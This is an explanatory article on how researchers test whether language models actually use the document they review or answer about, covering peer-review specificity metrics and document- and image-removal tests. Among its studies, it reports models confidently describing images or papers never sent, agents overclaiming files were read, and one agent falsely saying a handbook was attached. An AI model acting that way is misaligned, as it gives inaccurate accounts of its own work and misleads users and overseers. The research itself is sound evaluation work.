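# Testing whether a language model engaged with the document it comments on

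## What engagement with a document means, and why a good comment does not prove it

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in response to text it receives. People use such models to comment on documents, for example to summarise a contract or review a scientific paper. The comments are nearly always fluent, but fluency is little evidence that the model used the document, because a model trained on thousands of reviews can produce another without being given the paper. Researchers have therefore built tests of whether a comment depends on the document, mostly for reviews of scientific papers.

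Journals and conferences use peer review to decide what to publish. Editors send each submitted paper to a few experts, who write reports on whether it is sound, clear and new. An automatic reviewer is a language model, or a system built on one, that writes such a report. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Text that never enters the window can affect the answer only through what the model learned in training. An LLM judge is a language model used to score or check another text. For example, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, gave GPT-5 a full manuscript, one review of it and a fixed scoring scheme, and had it rate the review on criteria including understanding, coverage and support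 by evidence.

### Engagement as dependence

A comment engages with a document when it depends on what the document says, so that a relevant change in the document would change the comment. Write M(q, d) for the comment that model M produces on document d under instruction q. Engagement is then a fact about two comments, M(q, d) and M(q, d′), where d′ is the same document with a relevant difference (a weaker result, a missing control group) or no document at all. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about images, sets up the comparison in this form: the response to question and image beside the response to the question alone. Its authors add that nobody can observe the failure from the first response by itself. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, draw the same line for medical and other images. Systems whose outputs do not shift when the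 image goes away are, they write, "by definition, not grounding their reasoning in that input". (Their "grounding" is engagement; the word usually has a narrower sense.)

Models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on an unchanged paper also differ. For this reason, *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores from 30 runs per article in each set-up. A difference between M(q, d) and M(q, d′) counts only if it exceeds the difference between repeated runs on d.

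Engagement also requires a comment to respond to relevant changes in the document. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) make two sorts of edit to the same paper. One sort breaks its logic, for instance by shrinking a large gain in a results table without changing the conclusion. The other switches American spelling to British or moves the tables to the end. A review should respond to the broken logic and ignore the spelling. A reviewer that did the reverse would depend on the document without engaging with it in any sense that matters to an author or editor.

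Dependence also comes in degrees. A comment can depend only on the paper's title, and a single review can mix comments that depend on the paper with others that don't. Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, split reviews into individual comments before scoring them, because comments within a review differ in quality and a single score for the whole review is noisy. The same reasoning supports testing engagement comment by comment.

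### One comment on two papers

Suppose an automatic reviewer receives two papers. The first presents a new spam filter and claims that it beats all existing filters, but compares it with only one, from ten years ago. The second presents a collection of recorded speech in a language with few speakers. Its authors trained one simple speech recogniser to show that the recordings are usable, and they claim nothing about how good the recogniser is. The reviewer writes the same comment on both papers: "The authors should add more baselines" (existing methods to compare against).

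The comment is right about the spam filter, since the headline claim rests on comparisons that the paper lacks, but wrong about the speech collection, where no claim depends on a comparison. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main conferences on language processing, warns its human reviewers about this kind of comment. According to its guidelines, a request to add X "can be made for most papers" and is valid only if the paper's argument depends on X.

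The reviewer could have written this comment without reading either paper. If seven in ten submissions compare against too few methods, a program that prints the same comment for every submission is right seven times in ten, but its output carries no information about any of them. So a comment can be correct without engagement. A model can also engage with a paper and still be wrong about it. It might read the spam paper, miss the results for German mail because they are on a later page, and object that the authors tested the filter only on English. The objection is false, but it depends on the paper, and placing the two tables side by side may well make it disappear.

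Specificity is how precisely a comment says what is wrong, or how much better it fits this document than others. "Compare the filter with these two", followed by the names of two well-known filters, is more specific than the original sentence, but anyone who knows the field could write it from the title. The same comment about the speech collection, naming two well-known recognisers instead of the filters, would be just as specific and still wrong.

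A comment is grounded if a reader can trace it to an identifiable part of the document that supports it. The comment "Table 2 has too few baselines" is grounded for the spam paper if Table 2 contains the comparison. But many papers put their main comparison in the second table, so a guess would often be grounded too. The comment "the main claim goes beyond the evidence" is not grounded because it doesn't point to any particular part of the document, though a reviewer may have reached it by checking every number.

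Usefulness and engagement can also occur separately. Advice that would have been the same for any paper may still improve the one on the spam filter. A remark that the caption of Figure 4 ends in two full stops depends entirely on the paper but helps hardly anyone.

Sadallah and colleagues define four qualities of a review comment: actionability (whether it tells the authors what to do), grounding and specificity (taken together), verifiability (whether the reviewer backs the claim with reasons) and overall helpfulness. All four are worth having, but none measures what the comment would have been if the paper had been different. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, notes that a scorer of this kind is given the comment but not the paper. Such a scorer therefore cannot measure dependence. An expert who has studied the spam paper for a day may write exactly the sentence that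 the one-sentence program prints. The expert and the program would then differ only in what they would have written about the speech collection.

Human reviewers also write stock comments. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, collected sentences in which human reviewers dismiss papers by rule of thumb. The most common type was a request for extra experiments without proper justification. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written reviews, gives "stronger baselines" as an example of formulaic criticism. A stock phrase is only a reason to be suspicious of a comment.

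### What a model can use in place of the document

The most general resource is knowledge of what documents of a type usually contain. This favours generic comments, which would fit many other documents of the same type equally well. Langfeldt and colleagues explain that models retain best what their training text repeats. Models should therefore reproduce a point like "The literature review is inadequate" much more readily than "The Old Norse discussion should mention ambiguous agency in middle voice verbs", which hardly any review has contained. A long enough list of common faults will also include some that the paper has, and model reviews can be long. In the data of Fichtl and colleagues, reviews by GPT-5 contained a median of 36 separate concerns, against 11 for human reviewers.

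A model may also remember the particular work. Papers and their reviews are often public, and Purkayastha and colleagues think models were probably trained on such reviews. It is less clear how much models remember about individual papers. Langfeldt and colleagues cite earlier work in which models seemed unable to identify who wrote individual articles, or when and where they appeared. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, reduce the risk by testing on papers published after the underlying models were trained. The problem is harder to avoid with famous facts. When *MGAL* (2026), a test of long-document reading, withheld the document, the model could still give 2030 as the target year for malaria goals. Asked how many obstacles the same kind of document listed, it answered "many", but the text listed two.

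The request itself also provides cues. Questions about a document hint at their answers through their wording and, in multiple-choice tests, through implausible wrong options. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays with the images removed, and it outscored radiologists on new questions from the same collection. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) states the consequence: "Accuracy does not expose the failure." A request for a review reveals less about the particular paper, but it still reveals what kind of comments are expected. Fichtl and colleagues, like others before them, put the venue's guidelines and evaluation criteria into the prompt, and a model given a form with a box for weaknesses can infer that it should find some.

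### Five places where engagement can fail

Between a document and a comment on it there are several steps, and engagement can break down at any of them:

1. The document never arrived.
2. The document arrived, and the model did not open it.
3. Only the title and abstract shaped the comment.
4. The model took in the text and did not use it.
5. The model noticed a problem and left it out of the comment.

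Documents fail to reach the model more often than one might expect. Uploads fail, and Asadi and colleagues observe that models asked about a missing image tend to describe one anyway. *Beyond Facts* (2025) records the same behavior with text, where models invented a missing article and carried on, only sometimes admitting that it was hypothetical. Part of a document can also be lost before it reaches the model. A converter first turns a word-processor file into plain text, and *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) reports that some converters drop headers, footers, footnotes, and text boxes. In its example, a manual has a pressure limit outside the main body, the converter skips it, and the summary omits the limit without any sign that something is missing.

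The problem of unopened documents arises with agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and call up files themselves. An agent with a folder of forty files may open thirty and write as if it had opened them all. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made sure that all the files in each task fitted into each model's context window, so lack of room could not explain why an agent left some unread. They count content as "read" when it enters the agent's context through a tool call, the command an agent uses to open or search a file. A log can show whether an agent read a file in this minimal sense, but not whether the text made any difference afterwards.

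A model can receive a whole paper and still base its comments on the abstract alone. Langfeldt and colleagues, using models available in early 2025, found that scores from title and abstract alone matched expert ratings about as well as scores from the full text, and concluded that the models were guessing quality rather than evaluating it. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) reports that most studies of article scoring now supply only titles and abstracts, because the full text does not improve the results. However, *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) found somewhat closer agreement with human reviewers when the model had the full paper. Equal accuracy also does not prove that a model given the full text relied only on the abstract, since two sets of scores can agree with experts equally well but depend on different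 parts of the paper. Editing the paper and scoring it again gives stronger evidence. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which rewording abstracts, contribution statements and discussions raised AI review scores while methods and results stayed the same.

Text that a model has taken in can lose out to what the model already holds from training. *ConvMem* (2026) gives a small, clear case. The document names a film-maker as Lev Yilmaz, and an agent trained on similar questions answers "Levni Yilmaz", the misprinted form in the test's answer key. *HealthContradict* (2025), a test on medical questions, turns this kind of failure into a rate. Take all the questions that a model gets wrong without any text, supply a text containing the right answer, and count how many it still gets wrong:

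over-reliance on memory = (number wrong both without and with the correct text) / (number wrong without the text)

A model can also answer from memory when it should say that the document does not contain the answer. *MemoReason* (2026) compared true documents with fictitious counterparts, about which the model could remember nothing, and found a hint of this that was not statistically significant.

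In the last case, the model's reasoning, the text it writes for itself before acting, depended on the document, but its comment did not. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to send a new employee a welcome message with the staff handbook. The agent noted in its reasoning that it could not read the handbook file and would be unable to attach it. It then sent a message saying that the handbook was attached. Dycke and Gurevych point out that a reviewer must likewise detect a flaw and then reflect it in the report. Leaving a flaw out is not always a fault, since no review can raise every concern and a paper's lack of novelty may take priority over a defect in its method. Dycke and Gurevych therefore measure the average effect of a flaw over many papers and do not require each review to mention it.

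Any of the five failures could produce a review that doesn't mention a fatal error on page nine. It matters which one occurred because they need different fixes, from a better file converter to a change in how developers train the model.

### Why most of the evidence comes from peer review

Peer review gives researchers free access to independent human comments on documents long enough that a model could easily skip parts of them. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes submissions, reviews and scores on a website called OpenReview, and the journal *Nature Communications* publishes reviewers' reports for many of its papers. In the samples Fichtl and colleagues drew, ICLR papers averaged about 15,000 words and *Nature Communications* papers about 11,000, with between three and four human reviews each.

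Scientific papers are also useful for testing because their faults can be known in advance. Some papers have been retracted, with the errors on public record, and researchers can insert errors into others. Dycke and Gurevych note that checking whether a paper's conclusions follow from its results requires little beyond the paper itself. Lack of field knowledge therefore doesn't explain why a reviewer misses an error of this kind. Retracted papers are less useful because the fault is often something like a plagiarised figure, which nobody could find from the text alone.

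The question is also of practical interest, because the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave every main-track submission one clearly labelled AI review. Fang and colleagues raise the key concern that such reviews may come from "a generic pass" over the text rather than careful investigation of each manuscript.

Research papers and their human reviews have drawbacks as test material. Several quite different reviews of one paper can all be good, so a difference between a model's review and the human ones proves little. Authors also revise after review, and a model that receives the revised paper will seem to miss faults that are no longer there. Fichtl and colleagues had to collect the ICLR submissions before the revised versions replaced them. For *Nature Communications* they could obtain only papers that the journal had accepted, which leaves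 out the worst ones. Research papers also follow a fixed pattern more closely than most documents do, so a generic comment is probably more likely to be right about a paper than about a memoir or a bundle of letters.

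## Scoring the comment itself: measures of specificity and grounding

The easiest tests of engagement to run use only the words of a comment, sometimes alongside other comments, and not the document itself. They are based on the idea that a reviewer who has engaged with a paper will usually write things that fit that paper and few others. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that area chairs (senior reviewers) at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning rated each review from 0 to 6, and that the description of a 0 began with "a generic review applicable to any paper". Researchers have tried several ways to compute a score for how specific a comment is to its paper.

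### Resemblance to reviews of other papers

A generic review resembles the human reviews of any paper about equally well. Gao, Brantley and Joachims (2024), in *REVIEWER2*, built a formula on this. It needs a set of m papers, one generated review for each, and the human reviews of all of them. It also needs a measure of how alike two texts are. Gao and colleagues use BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by meaning in context, so that paraphrases count as similar. The calculation for one generated review has three steps:

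1. Compare it with each human review of its own paper and keep the highest similarity.
2. Compare it with each human review of a different paper and again keep the highest. Do this for the other papers and take the mean.
3. Subtract the second number from the first.

The specificity of a system is the average of these differences over all its reviews. Write ŷᵢ for the generated review of paper i and yᵢⁿ for the n-th human review of that paper:

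specificity = (1/m) Σᵢ [ maxₙ sim(ŷᵢ, yᵢⁿ) − (1/(m−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ maxₙ sim(ŷᵢ, yⱼⁿ) ]

The formula uses the highest similarity rather than the average because human reviewers of the same paper raise different points, and a good review needs to resemble only one of their reviews.

The spam-filter paper can serve as an example again, with invented numbers. Review A objects that the new filter beats only one rival, which is ten years old. Its similarities to the paper's three human reviews are 0.78, 0.84 and 0.80, so the first step gives 0.84. Its best matches among the reviews of three other papers are 0.70, 0.72 and 0.68, with a mean of 0.70, so it scores 0.84 − 0.70 = 0.14. Review B says that the paper is well written but needs more experiments. Its similarities to the same human reviews are 0.79, 0.81 and 0.80, and its best matches elsewhere are 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, so it scores 0.81 − 0.79 =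 0.02. The two reviews are almost equally similar to the human reviews, and most of the gap between their scores comes from the subtraction. Gao and colleagues used the measure to show that ordinary training on human reviews can make a model's reviews more generic.

The result depends on which other papers go into step 2, and Gao and colleagues drew them at random. A review that merely mentions spam and filters will look specific when compared with reviews of papers on speech and vision. If all the other papers were about spam filters, only the review's actual criticisms could make it look specific.

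The formula also treats human reviews as the standard, but they are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, sorted the opinions in reviews of 3,900 machine-learning papers into 23 categories. On average, a single reviewer covered 5.1 categories, and all the reviewers of a paper together covered 9.2. A correct and precise remark in a category that no reviewer covered gains nothing from a comparison with the human reviews, and Deng and colleagues confirmed that machine-written opinions in such categories get lower scores. In 37% of the human reviews, they also found an opinion that the paper's authors had disputed and that the meta-review, the area chair's summary, did not uphold. *CoCoReviewBench* drops those opinions and scores a model only in categories where at least one human reviewer commented.

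### Repetition across a model's own reviews

Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, did without human reference reviews. Their measure, part of a dataset called ReviewCritique, adapts an old formula from search engines, which gives a word a high weight if it is frequent in one document and rare in the rest of the collection. Du and colleagues apply it to whole sentences, and they reverse the first half, so that repetition within a review lowers the score too:

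score = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ log(nⱼ / Oᵢⱼ) × log(m / Rᵢⱼ)

Here m is the number of reviews and nⱼ is the number of sentences in review j. Oᵢⱼ counts how often sentence i, or something close to it, occurs in that review, and Rᵢⱼ counts how many of the m reviews contain something close to sentence i. The counts are soft, so a sentence with a similarity of 0.6 adds 0.6, and one below 0.5 adds nothing.

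Suppose a model has written 20 reviews of 25 sentences each. A sentence that appears only once across all the reviews contributes log 25 × log 20, or about 9.6 with natural logarithms. If ten of the reviews contain the same sentence, each copy contributes 2.2. A sentence that appears in all 20 contributes nothing, since log(20/20) is zero.

Du and colleagues computed the score for reviews of 20 papers on language processing. Human reviews scored 6.04, Claude Opus 4.09, Gemini 1.5 3.82 and GPT-4 3.34. The models' scores fell most sharply in the part of the review about clarity, because they praised the writing of every paper. The human reviewers and the meta-reviewer had agreed that the writing was unclear in 15% of the papers. That is only three papers, and all three models are long out of date, but praise that never varies is as uninformative as the stock request for baselines. The models'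 ratings also hardly differed between accepted and rejected papers, averaging 7.43 and 7.47 out of 10, while human reviewers gave 6.41 and 4.81.

This measure detects stock phrases well and nothing else. A program that printed unrelated sentences at random would beat the human reviewers.

### A scale for single comments

For their dataset, RevUtil, Sadallah and colleagues have people, and then a trained model, rate each comment from 1 to 5. The rating combines grounding (whether a reader can tell which part of the paper the comment is about) with specificity (whether a reader can tell what is wrong with that part). Grounding counts for more because authors must first find the passage.

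| Score | Part of the paper | Fault | Sample comment, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not identifiable | Unclear | The analysis is poor. |
| 2 | Authors must guess | Unclear | On many datasets the improvement over other approaches is marginal. |
| 3 | Authors must guess | Clear | Some figures need more precise captions that define every variable. |
| 4 | Clear | Unclear | In Figure 7, one of the methods seems out of place. |
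| 5 | Clear | Clear | The differences in Table 2 are so small that nobody can tell which of the proposed methods work. |

Three annotators scored each of 1,430 comments. Their agreement on this scale was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This was the lowest agreement for any of the four qualities that Sadallah and colleagues measured (agreement on actionability was 0.61). The annotators disagreed mostly about comments that point to a part of the paper without naming it. For "The method is only tested on two datasets", some annotators thought that the authors would know where to look and others did not. "The authors should add more baselines" is the same kind of comment, so the scale is least reliable for the comments where it matters most to know whether the model engaged with the paper.

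Sadallah and colleagues then trained a small open model to apply the scale. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) used that model to track human reviews across venues and years. It reports a moderate agreement of 0.53 between the model's grounding scores and human scores, which is no worse than the annotators' agreement with each other. In *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) found that model judges not trained for the task often fail to reason from the criteria they are given, and got better results on the RevUtil scales from models that were.

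Sadallah and colleagues compared 95 comments by human reviewers with 47 by GPT-4 on the same 20 papers. The trained scorer rated the human comments as better grounded, and the difference was statistically significant. One of the researchers scored the same comments by hand and also rated the human ones as better grounded, but that difference was not significant.

Later schemes often combine specificity with other qualities in a single score. In *PRISM* (2026), an LLM judge splits a review into single comments and gives each comment 0 to 2 points each for actionability, specificity, justification, proposed solution and tone. The comment's score is the sum divided by ten. A comment that gets no points for specificity but full marks on everything else still scores 0.8, so a reader interested in engagement has to look at the specificity points separately.

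### Whether readers prefer specific comments

In *MARG*, D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues (2024) asked nine researchers to upload papers and rate the comments that three systems built on GPT-4 wrote about them. The researchers did not know which system had written each comment. They judged each comment's specificity (with "generic" defined as "could apply to many papers"), its accuracy, and whether it was good, neutral or bad overall. The best system divided the paper among several copies of GPT-4, which exchanged messages about it. The researchers rated 71% of its comments as specific, compared with 40% for each of the other two.

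Among the comments rated as accurate, the researchers rated 57% of the specific ones as good, but only 19% of the generic ones. Accuracy mattered even more, since they rated 97% of comments with a major inaccuracy as bad. Even among the comments that were both fully accurate and very specific, they rated only 59% as good. The rest were presumably of little use, like the remark about the full stops in the caption of Figure 4.

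With only nine raters, these figures are rough. Specific comments also tended to be more accurate, and D'Arcy and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect how raters judged specificity. They give the example of a comment that the paper has only one baseline and should add more. This is clearly boilerplate if the paper has five baselines, but if it has one, the comment seems to show an understanding of the paper, and a rater may call it specific. The specificity ratings would then partly measure whether a stock comment happened to be right.

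### What the comments are about

A coarser method ignores the wording of each remark and records only what it is about. In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) classify each remark by its target, meaning what it addresses (the problem, prior research, method, theory, experiments, conclusion or the paper as a whole), and its aspect, meaning the quality it judges (impact, novelty, clarity or validity). "Add more baselines" is labelled experiment and validity. A model assigned the labels, and its agreement with the researchers' own labels on 327 remarks was about 0.85.

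Shin and colleagues compared labels for eight models' reviews of nearly 700 rejected ICLR conference papers with labels taken from the experts' meta-reviews. Their score, F1, combines the share of the model's labels that are also among the experts' (precision) with the share of the experts' labels that are also among the model's (recall). Suppose the experts' criticisms concern the validity of the experiments and the novelty of the method, while the model's concern the validity of the experiments, the clarity of the method and the validity of the theory. Precision is then 1/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.4. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the eight models, with an F1 of 0.37.

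The models often praised novelty and hardly ever criticised it, though lack of novelty was a common complaint among the experts. The models also made about the same number of points about every paper, while the number from human experts varied. The two Llama models averaged 3.17 strengths and 3.15 weaknesses. The steady count suggests that the number of points depended on the form of the review, but it doesn't prove that the points were generic.

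The models' F1 scores above 0.8 on criticism of experiments are weaker evidence of engagement than they seem. Reviewers find some fault with the experiments in most rejected papers, so a program that always asks for more baselines would score just as well. The labels also don't distinguish specific remarks from vague ones. Both comments in one pair from the data of D'Arcy and colleagues would get the same label, though the human reviewer asks for comparisons with two named methods for fair federated learning (a way of training one model on many people's data) and the generated comment asks for a comparison "with existing methods".

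Models from 2026 still raise some subjects more often than human reviewers do. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compares human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions with reviews by current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Models and humans shared several main complaints, but the models objected more often to insufficient baselines, and the humans more often to the cost of running the method. The models may be right more often than the humans here, but a count of subjects can't show whether they are, because it doesn't record which of the 300 papers lacked baselines.

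### Whether a criticism disputes something the paper claims

*CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of grounding, in which a criticism is grounded if it disputes a particular claim in the paper. Researchers in the field read 60 reviews of 41 papers rejected by NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. They marked 168 criticisms that seemed to be about claims and linked each one to the claims it disputed. Four models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1) then attempted three tasks, with the full paper provided as input.

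In the first task, the model received a human criticism and had to find the claims the critic disputed. All four models agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. But exact-match agreement between two experts in a pilot was also low, with an F1 of only 0.29, so the task itself partly explains the models' low agreement.

In the second task, the models had to rewrite a human criticism to make it more specific and better grounded. Two judges, who did not know which version was the original, compared 20 pairs per model. Most often they saw no difference. They preferred o3-mini's version in 30% of cases and the original in 7.5%, but in another 17.5% o3-mini had changed the meaning. For o1, they preferred the original more often than the rewrite. Many rewrites were only more polite, and some were worse. For example, GPT-4o dropped the line number from a reviewer's comment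 that began with "Line 78".

The third task comes closest to real reviewing. The model received a claim that a human reviewer had disputed and had to find a weakness in it without help. GPT-4o compared the model's criticism with the reviewer's and, for every model, judged that they raised different issues in more than 80% of cases. Ou and colleagues note that a different issue can still be a real one, but when they read the models' criticisms, they found them too generic and sometimes plainly wrong. In one case, a model denied that the paper discussed the claim at all.

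### Copied details, invented details and sound general remarks

One criticism that Ou and colleagues call generic is "a lack of precise evidence linking GSNR to controlling the generalization gap". (GSNR is a signal-to-noise ratio computed while a model trains, and the generalization gap is the drop in performance on new data.) Without the paper's own terms, it reads "there is little evidence that X controls Y", which a reviewer could write about any claim of that form. Such a comment can still score well on every measure based on text alone, because the technical terms make it more similar to human reviews of the same paper, distinguish it from the model's other reviews, and help the authors find the passage.

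This kind of copying is common. Du and colleagues found that 53% of the sentences in which models listed a paper's strengths only rephrased the paper. Such sentences are highly specific and show that the model received the text, but they don't assess the paper. Human reviewers had questioned about half of the strengths that the models listed for rejected papers.

Newer models refer to specific places in a paper more often than people do. Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5's reviews cited figures, tables, sections and equations far more often than human reviews did, while a Llama model's reviews rarely did. In *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written reviews, GPT-5's reviews with more than five such references scored 0.30 points higher on the RevUtil grounding scale than its reviews with none, and for a Qwen model the difference was 0.78. The scale is meant to reward these references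 because they help authors. But a model can take "Table 3" from the paper and attach a criticism it would have made of any table, so a reference alone doesn't show that the criticism depends on the paper.

A model can also make the details up. Suppose a review of the spam paper says that Table 4 shows the filter blocking 9% of legitimate short messages and that the authors never discuss this. The comment gets a 5 on the RevUtil scale even if the paper has no Table 4, because the scorer is given only the comment. Sadallah and colleagues tried giving the full paper to the model that produced their training labels. For 100 comments, its grounding scores then agreed less with the human scores, probably because the extra text was a distraction. But the human annotators had also scored the comments without the papers, so the comparison could not show whether access to the paper helps to catch invented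 details.

Deng and colleagues found that AI reviewers were correct less often than human ones and were prone to inventing things. Vague comments are less likely to be wrong. Du and colleagues found that lack of expertise accounted for 18% of the faulty sentences in human reviews but only 7% of those in the models' reviews, and they attributed the difference to the models' reviews being superficial. A score that rewards detail without checking it therefore encourages specific claims that may be false. To discourage this, the scoring guide of *ActReview* (2026) instructs the LLM judge to penalise suggestions that "invent paper content" and sets a score of 0 for hallucinated ones. The judge can follow that instruction only if it has the paper and checks the suggestions against it, which LLM judges do not always do.

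The opposite error is to mark down a general comment that is correct. Some faults have no location, such as a paper's failure to say what problem it solves. Sadallah and colleagues found that their labelling model often gave low grounding scores to comments about a paper's overall writing or formatting, although human annotators considered them grounded. Ou and colleagues' stricter standard excludes even more. Of the 168 criticisms their experts had identified as being about claims, 48 disputed no particular claim, and the scheme already excluded most remarks about missing experiments or related work. "This paper is hard to follow" would have been a correct comment on three of the twenty papers in the ReviewCritique test, and more informative than the praise the models gave, but it would still have scored low for specificity.

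## Taking the document away

In the removal test, the tester sends the usual request but leaves out all or part of the document, then checks whether the model says that something is missing. If the model answers anyway, the tester also checks how good the answer is. A scorer that never sees the paper can give full marks to a comment that cites an invented Table 4. The removal test makes such inventions easy to recognise, because a model without the paper cannot have taken any detail from it.

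The clearest experiment of this kind used images. A question about a particular X-ray seems impossible to answer without the X-ray, and if a model describes an X-ray that nobody sent, the description is obviously made up.

### Questions about pictures that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open questions about pictures, with ten in each of 20 categories. Examples include what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray" and what number is on a licence plate. They sent the questions to models without the pictures and without any hint that a picture was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing picture or showed any uncertainty. The researchers counted all other answers as "mirages", meaning confident descriptions of something the model never received.

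The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged over the categories, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Many of the answers were very detailed. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the features a textbook would list. Gemini 3 Pro counted exactly 98 people in a crowd.

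The invented content was also skewed. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a non-existent medical image, 200 times for each of five types of image, it reported diseases far more often than normal findings. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which call for urgent treatment. A model that reviews a missing paper might similarly favour common faults, though this experiment did not test that.

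The wording of the request strongly affected the results. When the researchers added a standard instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat websites did better than their APIs, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed the advantage. "Please review the attached paper" also implies that a paper is present, so a failed upload may be especially hard to notice after such a request.

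### How much accuracy survives

The second half of the test needs questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), once with the images or video frames and once without, and divided one accuracy by the other:

mirage score = (accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images) × 100%

A score of 100% means the images added nothing to the model's accuracy. The models averaged 70% to 80% across the six benchmarks. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

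The calculation is easy to follow for MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. Without the images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions correctly, or 43.8%. With them it reached 61.5%, and 43.8 / 61.5 is 71%. The counts that Asadi and colleagues publish give these ratios for three of the models:

| Model | Correct without images | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Ratio |
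|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 456 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 468 | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |

The last row doesn't fit the paper's summary claim that, for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and the images added 36.7 points. The counts come from a later stage of the study, so they may reflect separate runs. Either way, the best of the three models with images was the worst without them, and an average of 70% to 80% hides differences of this size.

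Lucky guesses also raise the ratio. MicroVQA questions have up to five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies gives 23.8 / 41.5, or 57%, which is a fairer estimate of how much of its skill remained without the images. The correction matters more for yes-or-no questions, which make up one of the medical benchmarks. On that benchmark, a model that scores 75% with the images would get a ratio of 67% by guessing at random without them.

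### Questions that no model could answer without the image

Asadi and colleagues do not claim that a ratio of 71% means the model mostly ignores the images, and some of their data count against that reading. In a procedure called B-Clean, they removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which was about three quarters of each benchmark. They then ran the models on the remaining questions with the images included.

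On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, 428 of 1,730 questions remained, none of which the three models had answered correctly without the image. With the image, GPT-5.1 answered 67% of them correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 68% and Gemini 3 Pro 73%. Luck on a second attempt could account for some correct answers, but far fewer than two thirds. The images changed the models' answers to most of these questions, even though GPT-5.1 could answer 48% of the full benchmark without them.

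On MicroVQA, by contrast, the three models scored between 15% and 23% with the images on the 240 remaining questions, about what random choice would give. The models may have got little from the microscope images. The filter may also have lowered the scores, because it removes questions that a model finds easy and keeps those whose wording misleads it. Asadi and colleagues warn that the scores after cleaning are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

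The removal test shows that the model did not need the document to reach a given score. A model that has the document may still use it, even for questions it could have answered from their wording alone.

### A small text model against radiologists

Asadi and colleagues built their text-only model, mentioned earlier, to test how well a model could answer questions from the wording alone after training on similar ones. They used ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on 100,000 of the questions and their answers, with the X-rays removed. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

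On the collection's private test set, the small model scored higher than all the large image-reading models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations supplied with the questions.

The model had studied 100,000 examples of how the questions and wrong answers in this collection are worded, and the radiologists presumably had not, so the result doesn't mean that it knew more radiology than they did. Asadi and colleagues suspect that some of the cues come from the language models people use to generate such questions, and argue that nobody can find all of these cues by reading through a benchmark. The result is more about the test than the model, because if a program can reach a score without any X-rays, the same score can't show that another program looked at them.

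### Telling the model that the image is missing

Before this study, benchmark builders often looked for questions that didn't need the image by telling a model that the image was missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this approach with leaving out the image without telling the model, using only GPT-5.1. In the guessing version, they told the model that the image "has been removed for this question" and asked for a best guess with a reason.

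Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without the warning in 23, better with it in 5, and equally well in 2. This seems odd, since the guessing version gave the model the same information about the question plus one more true fact.

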